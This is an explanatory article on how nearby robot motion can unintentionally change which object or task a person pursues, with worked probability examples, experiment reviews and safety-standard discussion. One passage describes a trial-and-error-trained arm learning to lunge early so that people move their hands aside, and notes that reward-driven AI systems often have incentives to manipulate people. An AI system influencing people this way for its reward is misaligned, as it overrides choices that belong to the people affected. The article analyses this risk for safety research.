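# How Robot Motion Can Unintentionally Change Human Goals in Shared Workspaces

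## What it means for a robot's motion to change a person's goal

In a shared workspace, such as a kitchen table or an assembly bench, a person and a robot can reach the same objects. The robot's motion can affect the person without the robot ever touching them. It can slow them down or make them take a longer path to the same goal. It can also change the goal itself, leading them to pick up a different object or start a different job, even though nobody planned that.

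A person and a robot arm share a table with two mugs, A and B. The person reaches for A, and the arm starts moving towards A too. The person might still take A, but more slowly or by reaching around the arm. They might give up on A and take B. Or, if this happens every morning for a month, they might come to prefer B and take it even when the arm is switched off.

A goal is the object, place or task a person is currently trying to reach or complete, and a goal change is a switch from one goal to another during a task. A person who gives up on object A and reaches for object B has changed goals, but taking a detour to A isn't a goal change, because the person still wants to end up holding A. Coming to like B more is a change of preference, which outlasts the encounter. Someone who switches to B because a robot arm is blocking A has changed goals, but most likely has the same preferences as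 before.

Psychologists make similar distinctions. *The human intention. A taxonomy attempt and its applications to robotics* (Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu, 2023) separates desire from intention. A person can hold several desires at once, even contradictory ones, and forms an intention by committing to one of them. The paper also separates a goal-oriented intention (which result the person is after) from an implementation intention (which actions will get them there). The mug belongs to the goal-oriented intention and the path of the hand to the implementation intention. The paper's survey found that roboticists have no agreed definition of "intention" and use the word for a trajectory, a speed profile, a handover point or the next object someone will pick up. So a paper reporting that a robot changed people's intentions may be describing only a change in the path of their hands.

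Offering both mugs again without the robot tests whether the person's preference has changed lastingly. Persuasive robotics, the study of how robots influence people, concentrates on social interaction. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (2022) gives the example of people who change their first answers to match those of a group of robots. By contrast, an arm hovering over a mug can lead a person to switch mugs without persuading them.

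### How a robot infers a goal

A robot cannot observe a person's goal directly, so it infers the goal from camera images of the person's moving hand, usually with Bayes' rule. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal the person might have, and updates it as the hand moves. Each goal's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a likelihood, which is the chance of seeing that movement if the person had that goal.

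Suppose A and B start out equally probable, and the hand makes a movement with likelihood 0.6 if the person wants A and 0.2 if they want B. Then

P(A) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

The likelihoods have to come from a model of how people move. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016) models the person as noisily rational. The probability of a movement is proportional to exp(β × V), where V is the value of the position it leads to. Positions closer to the goal have higher values. β measures how reliably the person makes good moves. At β = 0 they move at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best move available.

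The probabilities 0.6 and 0.2 follow from this model. Suppose the hand can move towards A, move towards B or stay midway, and that for someone who wants A, β times the extra value of moving towards A is about 1.1. Since exp(1.1) is about 3, the three movements have weights 3, 1 and 1, or probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For someone who wants B, the movement towards B has the weight of 3, so a movement towards A has probability 0.2. Each movement is stronger evidence of the goal when the person is more reliable. Doubling β changes the weights to 9, 1 and 1, and a single movement towards A then raises the belief that the person wants A to 0.9.

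Liu and colleagues tested their scheme on people, but only on people steering cartoon avatars around a screen. A robot that inferred the next goal and replanned early finished the joint task faster than one that waited for the person to arrive. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) applies the same noisy-rationality model to a person steering a robot by joystick towards objects on a table. The system commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold. If the threshold were 0.8, the system would commit to mug A only after a second movement towards it, which brings the belief to 0.9.

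This method is slow to recognize that a person has changed goals. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks* (2022) notes that researchers typically represent a person's intention as one fixed variable. A person's earlier movements towards A therefore still count as evidence for A after they switch to B. If the belief in A has reached 0.9 before the switch, three movements towards B lower it to 0.75, then 0.5, then 0.25, so B becomes the more likely goal only after the third movement.

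The likelihood in Liu and colleagues' model also leaves out the robot's actions, so a robot using it can mistake a detour it caused for a change of goal. If the robot's arm blocks the direct path to A, a person who still wants A may swing wide, on B's side of the table. Starting from equal priors, the model treats this as an ordinary movement towards B and lowers the probability of A to 0.25. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) makes the likelihood depend on the robot's actions as well. If, when the arm is in the way, people heading for A swing wide with probability 0.5 and people heading for B make the same movement with probability 0.6, the probability of A is 0.5 / 1.1, or about 0.45.

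### Influence and its baseline

Even a perfect belief about a person's goal does not show whether the robot affected that goal. Determining this requires a baseline, which is what the person would have done if the robot had stayed still, been absent or followed a stated reference motion. The robot's influence is the difference between the person's actual behaviour and that baseline.

Take some invented numbers. If the arm stays still, the person takes mug A with probability 0.8. If the arm heads for A, they take it with probability 0.3. One plausible reason for the drop is that people run the robot's inference in reverse: Dragan models them as working out a robot's goal from its motion, and someone who thinks the arm is about to take A may well leave it. A simple measure of the influence is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across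 the options:

½ × (|0.3 − 0.8| + |0.7 − 0.2|) = 0.5.

The distance runs from 0 (no effect on the choice) to 1 (the two sets of choices never overlap). Here it means that the arm's motion changes which mug the person ends up with at least half the time. The true share could be higher if the motion also draws some people from B to A, because the opposite changes would partly cancel out. The figure includes both people who set out for A and then switched to B, which is a goal change in the strict sense, and people who would have gone for A but saw the arm and went for B from the start.

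Driving researchers tend to use another measure. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) compares a conditional prediction, which forecasts a driver's path given a particular plan for the other car, with a marginal prediction, which doesn't take that plan as an input. It defines the degree of influence as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates the other. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that this divergence is not symmetric. For the mugs, it is about 0.58 in one direction and 0.53 in the other (in natural-log units). Total variation is easier to interpret, and with only two mugs, using it loses little information.

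The choice of baseline matters much more than the choice of measure. Suppose the person takes A with probability 0.3 when the arm reaches for it, 0.8 when the arm is still, and 0.9 when there is no robot in the room, because even a parked arm crowds that side of the table a little. The reach has an influence of 0.6 compared with an absent robot and 0.5 compared with a still one. If the arm usually sweeps past A, and the person usually takes A with probability 0.4, the same reach has an influence of only 0.1 compared with the arm's usual motion.

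All of these baselines are in use. *Leveraging Neural Network Gradients within Trajectory Optimization for Proactive Human-Robot Interactions* (Schaefer, Leung and colleagues, 2020) uses the absent robot. Its planner steers the robot among simulated pedestrians so that their motion changes as little as possible from what it would be without the robot, and it gets that baseline by making the prediction network ignore the robot. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) also removes the robot car from the scene and predicts again. A still robot is easy to set up with real people. In the experiment in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning* (2016), each subject did three runs beside a motionless robot before it began to move, although these runs were for practice, not comparison.

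Tolstaya and colleagues' marginal prediction amounts to a fourth baseline, an average over everything the other party might do. If the arm stays still half the time and heads for A the other half, the person takes A with probability 0.55 on average. The probabilities under the two motions each differ from that average by 0.25, so staying still counts as having as much influence as reaching for the mug. If the arm heads for A nine times out of ten, the average falls to 0.35 and the reach scores only 0.05, so the measured influence of a reach shrinks as the arm reaches more often.

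The choice of baseline can even reverse what a robot does. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) penalized a simulated robot car for leaving a human driver worse off than in a baseline world. The three baselines were a world with no robot car, one where the car did nothing but help the human, and one where it carried on as before. In one test, a simulated human tried to turn right as the robot car came straight on from the left. Under the first two baselines, the robot slowed down and let the human turn. Under the third, the human would have had to slow down anyway, so the robot went first without penalty. The penalty doesn't measure changes in the driver's goal, but the choice of baseline matters there too.

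The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to install the arm should compare having it with not having it. For a planner choosing between motions, a still arm is probably the fairest comparison, since the arm will be on the table either way. Comparing a motion with the arm's usual motion can reveal an unusual problem, but not one that is present in the usual motion too.

A baseline of how someone behaves beside a still arm can also become outdated, since their behaviour may change between the first week and the tenth. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) criticises earlier work for optimising against a static model of a person even though the person's perception of the robot keeps changing.

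### A definition built for deliberate influence

Much of the formal work on influence is about robots that seek it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), for example, a kitchen robot fetches ingredients common to salad and stew in order to bring the person to the point where their next move gives away which dish they are making. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give a definition that suits this kind of robot. They start from an initial robot policy, meaning a rule that turns what the robot has observed into actions, and a baseline policy for the human. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

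- its expected total reward is higher than that of the initial robot policy;
- the human, when interacting with it, follows a policy different from their baseline one.

Their example is an autonomous car whose task is to keep a speeding driver at a safe speed. It merges into the driver's lane, the driver turns cautious, and the car's reward goes up. (The same paper develops a control method for keeping up such influence over many encounters.)

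The robot arm might instead have a job unrelated to the mugs, such as carrying a plate across the table. Its path runs close to A, so the person takes B instead. If the plate arrives at the same time as it would have otherwise, the arm's reward doesn't change and the reward condition fails. If the person's hand blocks the arm while reaching for B and delays the plate, the reward falls and the condition fails again. Under this definition, no influence has occurred in either case, even though the person has the wrong mug.

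Sagheb and colleagues deliberately leave such cases out. They mention measures based on removing the robot or on departures from a person's normal behaviour, but object that not every departure is meaningful. They also want a measure that a robot can optimise, and they consider only settings where each side's reward depends on what the other does. That restriction is reasonable for teaching a car to merge, but it is the wrong way to select cases that matter for safety, because the harm to the person doesn't depend on whether the robot gained. An earlier paper from the same group, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), used a broader definition that included any action that emerges from the robot's optimal policy and causes people nearby to change their behaviour. That definition covers the lost mug if the shortest path for the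 plate is the optimal one.

The 2025 definition is also looser than it first appears. Its reward condition compares total rewards and doesn't require that the human's change cause the gain. A faster motor, for example, could raise the arm's reward whatever the person does. If the faster motion also happens to scare the person away from A, the accident meets both conditions. Sagheb and colleagues clearly don't mean to include such cases, since they describe influence as intentional change, but their formal definition includes them.

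The condition on the human's policy has the opposite problem. A policy in the paper's sense takes the robot's past actions as an input, so someone who always follows the rule "take A unless the arm is near it" never changes policy, even though they give up A whenever the arm is near it. Read strictly, the condition does not count this as a change. To identify goal changes, it is safer to compare what people choose than the rules they follow.

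Influence can be defined and measured without reference to the robot's reward. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, call a robot's action influential if knowing about it makes the person's next position easier to predict. They recorded six people chatting with a remote-controlled robot. People tended to step back after the robot had finished moving closer, and to step forward as soon as it began to back away. This evidence comes from real people, but it covers only about 15 minutes and concerns distance rather than goals.

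A person can also change goals for reasons unrelated to the robot. Suppose they set out for A while the arm is moving, notice a chip in A's rim, and take B instead. The arm didn't influence this change, because they would also have noticed the chip if the arm had been still. The chip lowers the probability of A equally in both cases, so it adds nothing to the distance between them. Sagheb and colleagues' formal conditions are less reliable here, because they require that the person's policy differ from the baseline, and a coincidence can produce that difference.

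Nobody could tell from a single reach whether the robot's motion changed the person's goal. In the running example, 20% of people take B when the arm stays still, and 70% do when it heads for A. If the motion never makes anyone switch from B to A, then two out of every seven people who take B when the arm heads for A would have taken it anyway.

### What "unintended" adds

Unintended influence is influence that the robot's objective does not target and its designers did not seek. The definition includes both conditions because the objective can differ from what the designers want, and because engineers rarely write down everything an objective will end up rewarding.

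*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a usable test for the objective. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money, but didn't intend to destroy the car.

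One arm can predict the person's switch to B, but its reward depends only on fetching A quickly. Going straight to A takes two seconds, and waiting for the person first takes five. If the person were going to take B even if the arm waited, waiting would still take five seconds, so the arm would still go straight for A. The goal change is therefore a side effect. Another arm has the task of keeping A on the table, and it lunges at the mug to drive people off. If they were going to take B anyway, staying still would work just as well, so the purpose of the lunge is to change their goal.

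A more troubling case lies in between. Suppose an arm learns by trial and error to fetch A quickly, and finds that an early lunge makes the person move their hand out of the way. If the hand were guaranteed to leave anyway, a gentle approach would be just as fast. Under Ward and colleagues' test, the goal change therefore counts as intended, as a means to speed, even though the designers never thought of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explains why such cases should be common: an AI system's reward often depends on what people do, so a system that can easily influence them will often have an incentive to.

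The arm that merely foresees the switch does cause unintended influence, but unintended influence isn't necessarily excusable. What Bob did to the car falls under what criminal lawyers call oblique intent, which *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes as covering side effects that a person knows to be virtually certain. In England and Wales, a jury may find that someone who bombs a plane for the insurance intended to kill the passengers, even if the bomber didn't want them dead. A 70% chance of a switched mug is well short of virtual certainty, so it is closer to recklessness, the conscious taking of an unreasonable risk. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on what is in mug B.

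All of this assumes a robot that makes forecasts, and many don't. An arm with no model of how people respond to it can't foresee a goal change, so any change it causes is neither aimed at nor foreseen. Leaving out such a model would then be an easy way to avoid blame. Ashton therefore also considers the people behind the robot, who may be negligent if they could have foreseen what it would do.

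## How nearby robot motion alters which object a person chooses

A robot arm can change a person's choice from mug A to mug B in several ways. It can take A or block the way to it. If its motion shows that it is heading for A, the person may leave A to the robot. The person may also treat the motion as a suggestion about which mug to take, and follow or reject it. Or the motion can interrupt the person while they are still deciding, so that they reconsider and choose differently. Experiments with people deal mainly with suggestion and interruption, and the results are weak. The case for blocking and yielding rests mostly on argument.

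The arm does not speak in any of these cases. A robot that tells people which mug to take may well change their choice too, but that would show the effect of speech rather than motion.

### Taking or blocking the object

If the arm carries A away, the person has to give up on it. If the arm only blocks A, they can wait, reach around the arm or switch to B. Suppose A is worth 1 to them and B is worth 0.7, and each second of waiting reduces the value of choosing A by 0.1. They will wait up to three seconds for A, and switch to B if they expect the arm to be in the way for longer. If B were worth 0.95, they would switch if they expected to wait more than half a second. Blocking should therefore make people who only slightly prefer A switch after much shorter expected delays than people who strongly prefer it.

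The closest evidence from human studies is about people giving up floor space. In *I Get It Already!* (Knight, Lee and colleagues, 2017), a robotic chair approached people working on a puzzle at a standing desk. The chair made one of three gestures meant to get them to let it pass, and they moved aside in slightly less than half the trials. The researchers measured whether people moved aside, not whether they gave up on the puzzle, so this is evidence that people yielded but not that their goals changed.

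A robot's motion can also affect how well people perform a task without changing their goal. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025), people in virtual reality took objects from a robot that moved with different speed profiles. They did better when the motion was smooth, apparently because of how the robot slowed down just before they took the object.

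### Showing where the robot is going

Legible motion is shaped so that an observer can tell early which goal the robot is heading for, which may require a less direct path. When two mugs, A and B, stand close together, a straight reach for A looks much like a straight reach for B until the gripper is nearly there. An arm that first swings out to A's side takes longer to arrive, but the person can tell sooner where it is going.

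A person watching the arm can apply Bayes' rule just as the robot does. In an invented example, the start of the straight reach has a likelihood of 0.5 if the arm is going for mug A and 0.4 if it is going for mug B. From even odds, seeing it raises the person's belief that the arm is going for A only to 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56. The swing has likelihoods of 0.3 and 0.05. It is less likely than the straight reach for either mug, but it raises the belief in A to 0.3 / 0.35, or 0.86.

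Say the person still values A at 1 and B at 0.7, and that if they and the arm go for the same mug, they get it only one time in five and otherwise get nothing. If p is their belief that the arm is going for A, then

value of reaching for A = 1 − 0.8p

value of reaching for B = 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8p)

B becomes the better choice once p passes about 0.63. The person carries on towards A after the straight reach but switches to B after the swing. Designers usually want legible motion because it helps people coordinate with the robot, but here it changes the person's goal. The person isn't necessarily worse off, since they avoid a race for the mug that they would probably have lost.

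The person leaves A only because they and the arm are competing for it. When the person and robot have to meet, as in a handover, the same legible motion should draw the person towards the robot's goal. *Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot built to do this on purpose. Thirty people each carried an object towards one of four places where the robot could receive it. The robot, a humanoid torso on wheels, started five metres away. It predicted the person's goal from their movement, and if another goal was closer to the robot, it drove towards a point between the two goals.

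In 54% of the trials that ended at one of the two places nearer the robot, the person had first headed for an outer place and then changed course without the robot speaking. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the predicted goal. In the remaining 16%, it slowed down and asked the person to choose. The researchers counted these trials separately to keep the effect of speech out of the 54%. One participant said afterwards, "I realized it was guiding me by its movements."

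Bo and colleagues give no matching figure for the trials in which the robot only followed the person or predicted their path, so it is hard to judge whether this is a lot of goal changes. They also put three obstacles between the goals to make people take different routes. Someone bound for an inner goal all along may have set off towards an outer one just to get around an obstacle. The participants' comments make it likely that some of the changes were real, but how many is unknown.

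### Suggesting an object

A robot that helps people before they ask can unintentionally suggest a choice. It guesses what someone wants and starts to fetch it, and if the guess is wrong, the person sees the arm hovering over a different object. *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making* (Newman, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of whether this changes what people choose.

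Each participant sat across a table from a robot arm, looked at three bins of unfamiliar candy, and chose one by pressing a button. The arm then fetched that bin, and the participant kept a candy from it, so they had a reason to choose the one they wanted. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. A simple model counted the looks at each bin, gave recent ones more weight, and converted the results into a probability for each.

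Everyone did a practice trial and then a control trial, and in both of these the arm stayed still until they had pressed a button. The third trial, with new candies, differed between groups. After five seconds, the arm moved towards the predicted favourite (the "collaborative" group), towards the predicted least favourite (the "adversarial" group), or not at all. The buttons lit up only after the arm had finished moving. The analysis covers 99 people, 33 in each group. (The paper reports recruiting 118 and excluding 21, which would leave 97.)

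On the control trial, the gaze model predicted which bin people wanted only modestly better than chance. It picked the bin they went on to choose 44% of the time, against 33% by chance (p = 0.025, where p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model were guessing). The chosen bin was among the model's top two 80% of the time, against 66% by chance.

People in the collaborative group took the bin the arm had moved towards significantly more often than people in the adversarial group did (p = 0.028). This does not prove that helpful motion sways people, because the collaborative arm moved towards the bin they already seemed to like best, and the adversarial arm towards the one they seemed to like least. The control trial suggests that if the motion had no effect, about 44% of people would take the predicted favourite and about 20% would take the predicted least favourite.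 The actual shares were 42% in the collaborative group and 15% in the adversarial group.

The fair comparison is with the group that saw no movement:

| | Arm moved towards that bin | Arm stayed still |
|---|---|---|
| Took the predicted favourite | 14 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| Took the predicted least favourite | 5 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

Neither difference is significant (p = 0.612 for the favourite and p = 0.751 for the least favourite). The top row follows from percentages that Newman and colleagues report, and the bottom row is inferred from their test statistics. Those statistics fit the p-values beside them if read as odds ratios from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables like this one. The paper labels them chi-squared, but chi-squared values that small would not give those p-values. The counts above reproduce all three printed ratios and their p-values.

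These results don't rule out an effect of the motion. Three more people in 33 is a difference of 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about -14 to +32 points. The researchers would have needed about 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9 points.

The groups also matched their names only loosely. After the experiment, Newman and colleagues trained a better gaze model on the data they had collected. According to its predictions, the arm had moved towards the favourite object for only 17 of the 33 people in the collaborative group, towards the second choice for nine, and towards the last choice for seven. Sorting people by these predictions didn't change the results. However, the new model was right only 54% of the time on the control trial, so its predictions aren't a reliable measure of what people wanted either.

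In the group that saw no movement, the original gaze model predicted choices on the third trial no better than chance (33%). Newman and colleagues suggest that some people were no longer choosing by taste, and participants' comments support this. One participant deliberately chose a candy in each position to test how well the arm could reach it. Another took the bin on the left to see the robot pick up each box. The robot's presence therefore affected which candy some people took, even when it made no suggestion.

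Other comments were about the robot's suggestion. One participant felt that the robot "wanted" them to take the middle bin and said they picked a different one because of that. Another briefly considered giving up the candy they wanted when the arm moved in front of it, but stayed with it because doing so would make the robot's job easier. A third would have taken the suggested box to save the robot work, but didn't like the colour of the wrapper. Eight of the 66 people who saw the arm move noticed little or no difference from the earlier trials.

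If some people follow a suggestion and others defy it, the two effects can cancel out in the totals. Suppose the arm points at a bin, five people switch to it to be helpful, and five who had wanted it switch away because they don't like a robot choosing for them. Ten people have changed goals, but the number who take that bin is the same as before. The counts in the table can't rule this out. The comments show that some people reasoned each way, but too few comments were volunteered to tell how common either reaction was.

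### Holding on to a goal

People can also notice when a robot is pulling them the wrong way and correct for it. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) set up a robot arm as a claw game in a public walkway. Thirty passers-by used a controller to steer the gripper over one of two cups of candy. Software gave equal weight to their commands and to "assistance" that pulled the arm towards points where there was no cup.

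Participants grasped a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts. The researchers then slowed the arm and raised the person's share of control to 80% for the 16 people who had done worst, and those people succeeded in 61 of 64 attempts. Everyone grasped a cup at least once. Some described looking for a position where the arm would stay steady despite the pull, then starting the drop from there.

The robot's pull didn't make people give up on the candy, but this is weaker evidence about mugs than it looks. The false targets were empty spots, so nobody had a reason to prefer one to a cup. Aronson and Short also counted either cup as a success, so someone who switched from the left cup to the right one would still count as having reached their goal. And people were steering the robot themselves, which is different from reacting to one that moves on its own.

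Aronson and Short also ran a computer game in which 24 people moved a spiked ball to pop bubbles, and here the software's help did affect what people aimed at. Seven people described aiming for clusters of bubbles when they had full control, and eleven did when the software shared control. In another version, the software moved the ball by itself and used the key presses only to guess which bubble the person wanted. Eighteen of the 24 then described going along with the robot. These are self-reports from a simple game, but they suggest that how firmly people hold on to a target depends on how much control they have.

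How a robot's motion affects a person's choice probably also depends on whether the person can see what the robot is trying to do. In a related study, which the US National Science Foundation's repository lists next to *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, people operated assistive robot arms that either did or didn't communicate what they had inferred about the person's goal. When the arms communicated this, people were more likely to step in if the inference was wrong and to let go of the controls if it was right. Legible motion, which makes the robot's goal clear, might likewise help people resist a wrong guess as well as prompt them to yield.

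### Interrupting a decision

A robot's movement may change a person's choice simply by distracting them while they are deciding, even if the movement means nothing to them. Suppose someone choosing between two candies would settle on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.4. Just after they settle on one, the arm moves and they start deciding again. If the second decision is independent of the first, the chance that it comes out differently is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Almost half the people would change goals, but 60% would still end up with A, so comparing the final choices of people who saw the arm move with those of people who didn't would not reveal the effect.

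Newman and colleagues' gaze data follow each decision as it develops. In the control trial, people seem to have ruled out one bin after about three seconds and then looked back and forth between the other two. When the arm stayed still on the third trial, their gaze pointed more and more clearly to the bin they were about to choose. In the adversarial group, the bin that the gaze model ranked first matched the final choice much less often after the arm moved, and the match rate recovered only shortly before people pressed the button. Newman and colleagues take this as a sign that the motion made people reconsider, perhaps from the beginning.

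That reading is reasonable, but the arm's recent motion may also explain where people looked. The arm had just stopped beside the bin they seemed to like least, and people look at things that have just moved. Newman and colleagues point out that the arm was still by then, so people weren't tracking its motion. But people could still have been looking at the arm, or at the bin next to it, after making up their minds. Newman and colleagues also describe the pattern as a trend in a graph and report no significance test for it.

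Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen (2016), in *Estimating and reshaping human intention via human–robot interaction*, deliberately used robot motion to interrupt people. They let 15 people act freely in a room with a bookshelf, a work table and a coffee machine. The room also held two robots, a chair and a small set of steps, both on motorised wheels, which the researchers drove by remote control from another room. In the case they describe in detail, a participant was busy at the computer when the steps, which stood in front of the bookshelf, began to move. The participant first tried to understand what had happened, then got up and went to get a book.

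Newman and colleagues report that the robots changed the intentions of 68% of these 15 participants, but that isn't a whole number of people. Ten would be 67% and eleven would be 73%. Durdu and colleagues don't give the figure in their prose. They write that the movements worked on some people and that others didn't respond.

The researchers estimated people's intentions with a hidden Markov model, which treats intention as a hidden state and infers it from a sequence of camera observations. A camera above the room placed the person in one of 42 grid cells, and a second camera classified their body as facing left, right or straight ahead. The model had learned from earlier recordings where people tend to be when they want a book, a rest at the table, a coffee or a look at the robots. The system compared the most likely intention when a robot began to move with the most likely one afterwards,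 and counted a success if the estimate had changed to the intention the researchers wanted.

Position and heading don't reliably show intention in this room. The steps stood in front of the bookshelf, so someone who walked over to inspect them would take a similar path to someone who wanted a book. The model also separated the two goals only narrowly in the example, giving the bookshelf a log-likelihood of −0.363 after the movement and the work table −0.424. If these are natural logarithms, the bookshelf was only about 1.06 times as likely. Durdu and colleagues watched the videos with the participants afterwards and checked the estimates against what they said they had intended. This helps, but people who have just seen themselves walk to a bookshelf may find it easy to say that they wanted a book.

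Durdu and colleagues also describe no control group, and people left alone with books, coffee and a computer will eventually move from one to another anyway. An earlier conference paper on the same set-up, by Durdu, Erkmen and Erkmen (2012), *İnsan-Robot Etkileşimi Yoluyla İnsan Niyetlerinin Tahmin Edilmesi ve Değiştirilmesi*, explicitly leaves out the possibility that someone changes their intention after a series of actions. It notes that such changes were uncommon in the recordings, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation in any single case. But a switch within seconds of a robot's movement is persuasive evidence of the robot's influence only if people rarely switch in other periods of the same length, and nobody measured how often they did.

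Once participants had got to know the robots, most no longer changed their intentions easily when the robots moved. This fits the idea that surprise caused the effect. Someone who has sat beside the same arm for a month may hardly look up when it moves, though the arm can still block their reach for a mug. Newman and colleagues showed each person the early motion only once so that it would be new to them, and their results may therefore overstate the effect on an experienced worker.

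### Measuring an intention without changing it

To show that someone changed goals, all of these experiments have to establish what the person wanted before the robot moved. Asking beforehand can influence the choice, because someone who has just said "the left one" may stick to it to be consistent, or start to wonder whether they really meant it. Asking afterwards is no better, because people make up reasons for what they have already done.

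Newman and colleagues took several steps to avoid this. They advertised the study as a "handover game" so that participants would think it was about how the robot passed objects, and they didn't ask anyone to explain a choice until the end. They also used a table-mounted eye tracker instead of a wearable one, because earlier research had found that people look at things differently when wearing a tracker. As a result, they had no reliable record of anyone's first intention, only the gaze model's estimate.

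Better gaze models can't entirely fix this, because their accurate predictions come too late. The improved model reached about 90% accuracy only around a second and a half before people pressed the button, which they did on average nearly four seconds after the buttons lit up. The arm had to start moving before the model was that accurate, when many people may not have decided on anything. If so, the arm would have affected how they formed a goal rather than changed one they already had.

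Another approach is to steer the person into a situation where their next action will reveal their goal, as the kitchen robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* does. The method assumes that people never switch goals partway through a task. If the steering itself makes someone switch from stew to salad, the robot will correctly infer that they are making salad but can't detect that they had wanted stew. The method therefore suits a robot that only has to help with whatever the person is making now, but it can't measure the robot's effect on the person's goal.

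Researchers can answer some questions without knowing a person's first intention or predicting it from gaze. If the arm moves towards one of the three bins at random and its motion has no effect, its bin will match the person's choice one time in three on average, however strong their preferences are. Any reliable departure from a third would show that the motion influenced choices. Detecting a rise in matches from 33% to 42% would take about 220 people, compared with about 880 if researchers compared two groups. This design would miss the influence if equal numbers of people followed and defied the robot, and it can't distinguish a changed goal from a newly formed one.

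To detect goal changes in the strict sense, the arm could wait until the person's hand is clearly moving towards a bin. The researchers can then see the person's first goal without asking, and count how often people turn back when the arm moves and when it stays still. Bo and colleagues and Durdu and colleagues both recorded something close to this with people walking across a room, but neither counted how often people turned back when the robot stayed still.

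## Why a goal change can be a hazard without a collision

A robot arm that makes people turn back from mug A may never touch them, in which case it is safe by the usual definition. *Tangles* (Benford, Garrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition from a survey by Lasota and colleagues, under which a robot is physically safe if it makes no unwanted contact with people and, where contact is necessary or hard to prevent, keeps the force below the thresholds for discomfort and injury. The definition works well when the robot is the only danger, but less well when the danger comes from what the person does next.

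### What physical safety covers

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification with guidance on robots that share a space with people. People and robots can work together in three main ways. In hand-guided control, the person moves the arm by hand. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches, and power and force limiting caps how hard it can press or strike. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, a distributor's summary, also lists limits on motion, minimum separation distances and several kinds of stop.

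Researchers often combine these methods. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that keeps a margin between the arm and the predicted position of the person's hand. It also plans every motion so that the arm can stop before a predicted collision. If contact happens anyway, the arm's mechanical design limits the damage. The paper puts the chance of serious injury from a collision with a modern arm of this kind at 5%, even at two metres per second.

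Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, give a formal definition. The person is safe if the robot isn't touching them, or if the impact is gentle enough. They measure the impact by

Ω = (1 + e) × |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H),

where v_R and v_H are the velocities of the robot and the hand, m_R and m_H are their masses, and e measures how much they bounce. If the arm has a mass of 4 kg, the hand has a mass of 1 kg and they don't bounce, a relative speed of 0.5 metres per second gives 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. Doubling the speed doubles the result.

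This definition doesn't depend on what the hand is holding or reaching for. If two workers' hands have the same position and velocity, it classifies them the same way, even if one is holding the right part and the other the wrong one. More accurate measurements of position and speed wouldn't distinguish them.

### The argument for a separate hazard

The argument has four steps:

1. A robot's motion can meet every limit on separation, speed, force and contact.
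2. The same motion can still change a person's goal.
3. The new goal can lead to harm, or override a choice that was the person's to make.
4. A check on contact alone can therefore miss the harm.

The claim that robot motion changes people's goals is the weakest part of the argument, because experiments with people have given weak results. But the case where a robot blocks an object requires few assumptions about psychology, and it shows that measures against harmful contact can even make goal changes more likely.

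Suppose a person will wait up to three seconds for mug A before mug B becomes the better choice. An arm that crosses in front of A at full speed blocks it for two seconds, so they wait. At half speed, the arm blocks A for four seconds, so they take B. The slower arm is safer by any measure of impact, but it changes the person's goal. Speed and separation monitoring could have a larger effect, because if the person's hand comes close enough to stop the arm in front of A, the arm will stay there until they draw back.

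### Fear and stress are different from a goal change

Some research on robot safety covers more than contact, but it focuses mainly on how people feel. *Motion Planning Combines Psychological Safety and Motion Prediction* (Ling, Liu and Tian, 2020) describes psychological safety as people believing the interaction is safe and feeling no discomfort from the robot's speed or path. The paper's robot monitors people's faces with a camera and slows down when an expression is unusual. Lopez and colleagues cite research linking faster robots to more stress and shared working areas to more mental effort.

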